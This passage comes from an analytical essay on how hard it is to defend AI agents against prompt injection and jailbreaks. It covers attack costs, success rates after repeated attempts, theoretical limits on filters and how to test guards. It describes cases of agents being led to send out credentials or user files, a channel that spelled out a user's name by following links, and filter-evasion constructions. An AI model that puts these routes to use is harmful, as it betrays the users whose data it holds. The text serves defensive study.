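A rate limit slows such queries down. At one query per second, 8,103 queries take a little over two hours. At 100 per day they take 81 days, by which time the defender may have changed the list. The limit has no effect on someone who rehearses on a private copy, where an attempt takes only computing power and nobody sees the failures. But the attacker can't copy the victim's situation, such as the user's request and the other documents the agent has read, so a text that works in rehearsal may still fail.

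An attacker who only plants text on a web page can't tell whether the guard blocked it, the model ignored it or no agent read the page. A defender can keep the attacker uncertain by withholding the guard's score and the name of the rule that matched, but this also makes it harder for honest users to correct false alarms.

### Being noticed

A failed attempt costs more than its price if someone notices it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker shut out with probability q, and otherwise has no consequence. The probability of succeeding before being shut out is

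p / (p + q).

With p at 0.1 per cent and q at zero, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. With q at 1 per cent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 9 per cent, even though the guard blocks no more attempts than before. An alert that someone acts on can therefore improve security more than a moderate gain in recall.

OpenAI may send accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to a human reviewer, remove their access to some capabilities or ban them. According to its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also trained that model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so a flagged attacker faces a stricter guard on the next attempt.

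This works less well against prompt injection. The author of a poisoned page has no account with the agent's provider, and the injection runs through the victim's account. A provider could block the page or warn other customers, but the attacker can put the text on another site. The attacker mainly loses the work of preparing the attack, if the defender learns enough from one failure to recognise the next version.

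Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a weaker protection called compromise recording. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet won't stop a thief, but the thief has to damage the cabinet to get in, so the owner finds out. NeuroTaint's audits of finished runs offer this kind of protection. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that compromise recording would work well in computers, because a clever intruder can repair the damage and alter the records. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related difficulty with agents. Once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, an ordinary log shows only a successful, authorised call.

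### A hundred attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 0.1 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give 9.5 per cent and 1,000 give 63 per cent.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 per cent of the time on single attempts and around 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. Both figures come from the same benchmark, by the security firm Gray Swan. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its article how it counted attempts, so the 0.1 per cent could be the rate for first attempts or an average over all of them.

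Adaptive attempts did worse than independent ones would have, which is surprising because an attacker who learns from failures should do better. This is probably because the cases in the benchmark differ in difficulty. Suppose 8 per cent of them are vulnerable, with a success rate of 1.25 per cent per attempt, and the rest are immune. The average rate for a single attempt is then 0.1 per cent, the same as if every case had a 0.1 per cent rate. After 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 72 per cent of the vulnerable cases and none of the others, or 5.7 per cent overall. For a given average rate, differences in difficulty always lower the result of repeated attempts, because a second success in the same case adds nothing, and repeat successes occur mostly in the easy cases.

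Tests of other models show the same gap. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's report on its system card, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

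| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Within each row, the measured rate is well below the rate expected if attempts were independent, except for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts, where the difference is small. The attacker may have raised the measured rates by learning, but not enough to reach the independent rates.

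This changes the earlier conclusion about targeted attackers. In the example with 8 per cent vulnerable cases, a vulnerable target takes 80 attempts on average, and this kind of attack never works on an immune one. The formula c/p combines the two groups and so implies an average of 1,000 attempts for every target. The difference doesn't matter to a mass attacker, since the average return per attempt is the same. But a targeted attacker who has chosen an immune victim can spend the whole budget on rewordings without result and has to look for another way in.

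The success of an attack can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In tests that VentureBeat describes, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 reached 78.6 per cent when the model used a graphical interface, and added safeguards reduced the rate to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards.

Success rates after many attempts can also mean different things. Anthropic tested Claude as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and reported an attack success rate of 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one did. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work in every environment, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 76 per cent of environments.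 The true share is probably lower, for the reasons above, but it can't be calculated from the published rate.

Sometimes the attacker needs only one attempt. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes detected nothing unusual. An attacker can choose the easiest way in. Here that was an email to an employee, which takes little effort even if a guard on web pages has made injection there much harder.

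### Expert hours

The number of attempts is a poor measure of an expert's effort, because an expert may think for an hour before making one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests for help with biological weapons or similar misuse. The specialists broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. They needed a new technique and over seven hours to break the newer one, about forty times as long.

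Defences have improved unevenly. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, said that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The 2026 figures are of the same order. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a time of about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI writes that the institute found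 universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours.

OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 testers help that real attackers lack: the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer. OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. Its best jailbreak succeeded 10 per cent of the time at first, but never after further changes to the safeguards. At an assumed $1 per hour, the search would have cost more than $700,000, while experts with inside information found other jailbreaks in hours. The comparison is rough because the two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards, but it suggests that information about a guard can help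 an attacker more than computing power.

If an expert charges $200 per hour, going from 10 minutes of preparation to seven hours raises the cost from about $33 to $1,400. That may put off an amateur who can't do the work alone. It hardly matters to someone pursuing $50,000, and for a mass attacker with a million targets it comes to about a seventh of a cent per target. The expense becomes serious if the attacker has to repeat it. When a provider finds and fixes a jailbreak within a day, a mass attacker needs another seven hours of expert work for the next day's attacks.

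Jailbreaking also differs from evading a guard that checks what an agent reads. A jailbreaker talks to the model directly, sees every answer and wants forbidden information, while an injection has to work unseen in the middle of someone else's task. These hours show roughly how long well-defended systems hold out against specialists, but nobody can convert them into the time it takes to get a planted sentence past a pattern list.

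### What is missing for taint trackers

The taint-tracker evaluations described earlier mostly used prepared attacks, so they don't show how much work a determined attacker would need. The closest figures are for AttriGuard, where 500 attempts per case did no better than 200, but AttriGuard doesn't track labels.

The effort needed to evade taint inference would be fairly easy to measure. A tester could have a language model reword a planted instruction until the match falls below the guard's threshold, check that the agent still carries it out, and record the number of attempts and what they cost. The number of attempts would probably be low for a guard that compares only words, and more informative for one that checks exact values such as account numbers.

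For label propagation, a more useful measure than the number of rewordings would be the hours an expert needs to find a tool with the wrong label, a summary that loses its origin or a harmful action that the policy permits. Anthropic describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers in order to run. Outside researchers hid instructions in a file, together with an access key for their own account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, but its description doesn't include how long the researchers spent finding it. The next flaw could take an hour or a year to find, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the length of such a search is very hard to estimate.

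For trackers that ask the user for approval, another measure of effort is how many requests an attacker must trigger before a tired user approves one. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts, and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Most of those prompts were presumably for harmless actions, so users may reject malicious ones more often. But even if they rejected half, an attacker who could trigger three separate requests would have a seven in eight chance of getting one approved.

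## What can be guaranteed, and what only raises the cost?

A guarantee is a property that holds for every input, as long as its stated assumptions are true, while a block rate is measured only on the inputs tested. A guard that stops 990 of 1,000 test attacks has a block rate of 99 per cent, but an attacker can try inputs that weren't in the test.

### What a fixed rule can promise

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts. It calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden text, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound.

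By these definitions, a pattern detector is exact for the policy "no text that contains a phrase on this list". A program can check any text against a regular expression in a single pass, so it can guarantee this policy by blocking every text with a listed phrase and nothing else. The same detector, though deterministic, cannot guarantee the policy "no text that tells the agent to disobey the user". It is neither sound nor permissive for that policy, because it lets through a full paraphrase of an attack and blocks a newsletter that quotes one.

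A narrow rule about actions can guarantee something more useful. If the mail tool refuses every address outside a fixed list, no email goes to an unlisted address, whatever the supplier's page contains and however often the agent rewrites it. Amer and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy names the harmful actions, and a monitor sees every action before it happens and can stop it, the monitor can enforce the policy exactly. No algorithm can do the same by reading a program's text and predicting whether the program will ever perform a harmful action.

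The guarantee for the mail rule, too, holds only if every email goes through the tool, the agent cannot change the list, and the tool reads addresses the same way the mail server does. It covers only what the rule states, so a listed coworker can still receive a false instruction, and data can still leave through a web request.

Willison, the developer behind the dual-LLM pattern, describes a rule of this kind that had an exception. Anthropic let Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so a planted instruction couldn't make it add private data to an attacker's address. The exception was that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site also obtained the user's home city and employer. Each choice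 among 26 links carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, enough to specify one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten clicks. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

A system can allow exceptions and still keep part of its guarantee. Garby and colleagues proved that the secrecy guarantee in their language still holds when a program explicitly raises the trust of a value.

### Can a filter enforce a rule about meaning?

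*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that no filter can reliably enforce rules about meaning. The paper considers a user who wants forbidden output from a model, but the arguments also apply to an agent that sends text to an attacker.

One argument against exact filters uses Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a given behavior and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that behavior. A language model can write programs, so a filter that blocked exactly the harmful ones would need such an algorithm. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to other policies. If a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Otherwise, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts, and every guard that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely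 many permitted ones.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce texts of limited length. With a length limit there are finitely many texts, so an exact guard could in principle look each one up in a table of correct verdicts. But nobody could fill in the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁸ sequences of twelve words.

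A guard can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some sound guard wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. The guard passes only a finite list of permitted texts, long enough to cover nearly all those that come up. But someone has to work out which texts belong on the list, and for some policies no single algorithm can do that in every case.

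Glukhov and colleagues' other argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user asks for, that the recipient can undo the code, and that the filter has no access to it. It also assumes that the filter must forbid any coded version of a forbidden text. Suppose the filter forbids "The key is 4471" and permits "Lunch is at noon". A code that swaps the two sentences turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. Because the recipient may know this code, the filter has to forbid the message about lunch as well. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

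This conclusion depends on requiring the filter to block anything that might be a code. An attacker would already need to know the key to set up the swap. Without it, they would have to use a general code, whose output often looks like gibberish that a filter can reject. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the output. A filter that also reads the request might notice the instruction to use a code. The later version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that attackers may not find the cases where Rice's theorem makes filtering fail, and that demanding provable filtering may therefore be "overly conservative".

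They also suggest a filter with a guarantee, which passes only texts from an approved list. An agent limited to 50 standard replies can never send a sentence that an attacker wrote, but it also can't summarize the supplier's page. It can still leak information, because, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, two permitted replies are enough to transmit a secret one bit at a time. A four-digit PIN would take 14 replies, since there are 10,000 possible PINs and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is the first power of two above that.

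### Filters weaker than the model

Even where an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Most real filters run much faster than the model they protect, because running a second large model on every request takes time and money. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

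The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which let a sender quickly lock a message that the recipient can open only after a set number of steps. The recipient gets two numbers, r and n, where n is the product of two secret primes. To find the key, the recipient squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. The sender knows the primes and can use them to find the key faster.

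For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The recipient needs ten squarings to calculate 2¹⁰²⁴ modulo 77. The sender knows that multiples of (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 can be dropped from the exponent. Since 1024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the sender needs only 2⁴, which takes two squarings. Both get 16. Real puzzles use very large primes and a far larger t, and cryptographers assume that nobody can skip the steps without knowing the primes, even with many processors.

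In the construction, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random digits. A program then writes an innocent-looking prompt, using these digits wherever it would normally make a random choice. The prompt reads like any other, so rejecting gibberish doesn't help. A specially designed model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

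The theorem therefore shows that such models exist if time-lock puzzles do, but not that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their constructed model may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes a broader claim, that the results should hold for every filter-based system, including future ones.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that the model is contrived in a later version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They argue that an outside filter has to work without knowledge of the model's internals, so it should work for all models, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This refutes a general guarantee about filters, but a company that filters its own model only needs the filter to work for that model.

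In experiments, Meta's filter Llama Guard missed 88 per cent of harmful prompts encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet, up from 34 per cent before encoding. This confirms that a filter can miss what a stronger model can read. But undoing a letter shift takes almost no computation, so the filter probably failed because it hadn't learned to decode the text, not because it lacked the computing time.

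A more powerful filter isn't a complete answer either. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that check a model's output, including filters that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm only becomes apparent after more computation than the filter can do. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

A defender could also reword prompts before the model reads them. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails for some models, assuming a watermark can survive the same kind of edit. Paraphrase weakened the watermark that Krishna and colleagues tested, so rewording might also destroy an instruction hidden in the choice of words. An instruction stated openly would survive, because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning.

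Neither impossibility argument undermines a label carried with the data, because the label doesn't depend on telling hostile pages from harmless ones.

### Two guards that each miss 10 per cent

Developers often combine imperfect guards. If guard A misses a fraction a of attacks, and guard B misses a fraction b of those, the pair misses a × b of all attacks. Suppose each guard alone misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, b is also 10 per cent and the pair lets through 1 per cent. If they miss the same attacks, b is 100 per cent and the pair lets through 10 per cent, so the second guard adds nothing. If B catches half of what A misses, b is 50 per cent and the pair lets through 5 per cent.

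Adding a guard usually adds false alarms. If two guards each flag 1 per cent of harmless texts independently, and either can block a text, together they block about 2 per cent of harmless texts.

Guards that check wording tend to miss the same attacks because a full paraphrase defeats them all. Suppose nine in ten attacks copy a known text and one in ten is a full paraphrase. A pattern detector and a text-matching taint tracker both catch every copy and miss every paraphrase, so together they miss 10 per cent of attacks, the same as either alone. The rule on email addresses misses only attacks that use a listed address. If one in ten attacks does so, regardless of wording, pairing that rule with either guard cuts the misses to 1 per cent.

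The difference is larger against an adaptive attacker. If the attacker paraphrases every time, the two wording guards miss every attack, while the pair that includes the address rule still stops 90 per cent. The attacker can also adapt to the rule by sending the email to a listed address, but an email that reaches only the victim's coworkers is often much less useful to the attacker.

Ball and colleagues give some evidence that similar checks fail together. They used the same filter twice, first on a prompt and then on the model's answer. Llama Guard missed 34 per cent of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. It then missed 59 to 67 per cent of the answers to the prompts it had missed, depending on the model, so 20 to 23 per cent of the attacks passed both checks. If the second check had also missed 34 per cent, only 12 per cent would have passed. This is only a hint, because they don't report how often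 the filter misses harmful answers in general, and answers may be harder to judge than prompts.

### Is partial protection worth having?

Willison judges a guard by the attacks it misses. In August 2026, Anthropic published tests of auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. When 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, 13.6 per cent refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. Willison agreed that this was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that 11 per cent would still get through. By his standard, a guard that catches 95 per cent of attacks fails, because an attacker who finds one of the other 5 per cent can keep using it.

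In a public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal its secret. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05 per cent, and this estimate applies only to attackers like those who took part. Willison wrote that the result gave "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

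Auto mode also had a perfect test result. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he claimed worked 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs, auto mode let the malicious program start and then blocked the command Claude issued to stop it.

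Willison later acknowledged that this wasn't a typical prompt injection. Claude ran ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file, rather than following a planted instruction. The attack doesn't contradict the test result, because the test measured only prompt injection, but either kind of attack compromises the user's computer.

The opposing view is that all practical security works by making attacks harder. People lock their doors even though burglars can get past most locks. Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor is the same idea, and CloneGuard's developers describe their scanner as better than no defence, but not a solution. A guard that stops 95 per cent of attacks can make a mass attack unprofitable, and rejecting it for being imperfect would leave users less protected.

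Which view is right depends on how much a successful attack costs, how often the attacker can try and whether the victim can undo the harm. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit for the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α · σ · λ.

Here α is the probability that an attacker is behind the use, σ is the probability that the attack then gets past the guard and succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If a company runs its agent 100,000 times a year, one run in 10,000 involves an attack, and 5 per cent of attacks succeed, it can expect ten attacks and half a success per year. At $200 per success, the expected loss is $100 a year, which is easy to accept, but at $1 million per success it is $500,000 a year.

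If each of the ten attackers can try 20 times, and the attempts are independent, each has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company can then expect more than six successful attackers a year, rather than one every two years.

λ depends partly on whether the damage can be reversed. If the company can cancel payments within a day, and its staff notice nine out of ten fraudulent ones in time, the average loss falls by 90 per cent. But nobody can undo the disclosure of a patient's records. Willison advises against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

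A 95 per cent block rate may therefore be enough for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check. For an agent that can transfer large sums or read patient records, the main protection should come from limits on what it can do, with detectors as an addition. Willison likewise favours running unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

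### How to test and describe a guard

A single block rate can hide the weakness that matters most. Suppose a test contains 800 fixed attacks, 150 light edits and 50 full paraphrases, and a guard catches 99, 90 and 10 per cent of them respectively. It catches 932 of the 1,000 attacks, or 93 per cent, but misses nine out of ten paraphrases. To avoid hiding this, a tester can report a separate block rate for each kind of attack.

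| Test | What the tester does | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Runs known attacks unchanged | Share caught |
| Light edits | Changes a few words | Share caught |
| Full paraphrases | Rewrites each attack until no distinctive run of words is left | Share caught |
| Adaptive attempts | Revises each attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out | Share of cases broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and what the attacker knew |
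| Harmless texts | Runs ordinary texts, and separately texts that quote or discuss attacks | False alarm rate for each group |

The tester should also run every attack without the guard. Some paraphrases are so vague that the agent no longer follows them, and counting these as blocked would overstate the guard's effectiveness. A guard that is supposed to ignore wording should get about the same results on the first three tests. A large difference would mean that some part of it depends on wording.

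For policies that no guard can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying which errors are acceptable, at what rate, in what kind of use and against what attacker. They also recommend naming who reviews the cases the guard gets wrong. A guarantee needs to state instead the exact rule, the assumptions behind it and every exception. For the mail tool, the guarantee might be "no email to an address outside the list, provided that all mail goes through this tool", with a note that the rule doesn't restrict what the emails contain.

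CloneGuard's *Limitations* page does much of this. Its developers report the share of adaptive attacks that got through and warn that their classifier can miss a short attack in a long file because it averages over the whole file. They also say they checked for false alarms only in coding sessions, and they advise users to treat the rules for browser and financial agents as experimental.

But the reported 16.7 per cent is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If it came from one success in six attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent. If it came from 167 successes in 1,000, the range is about 14 to 19 per cent.
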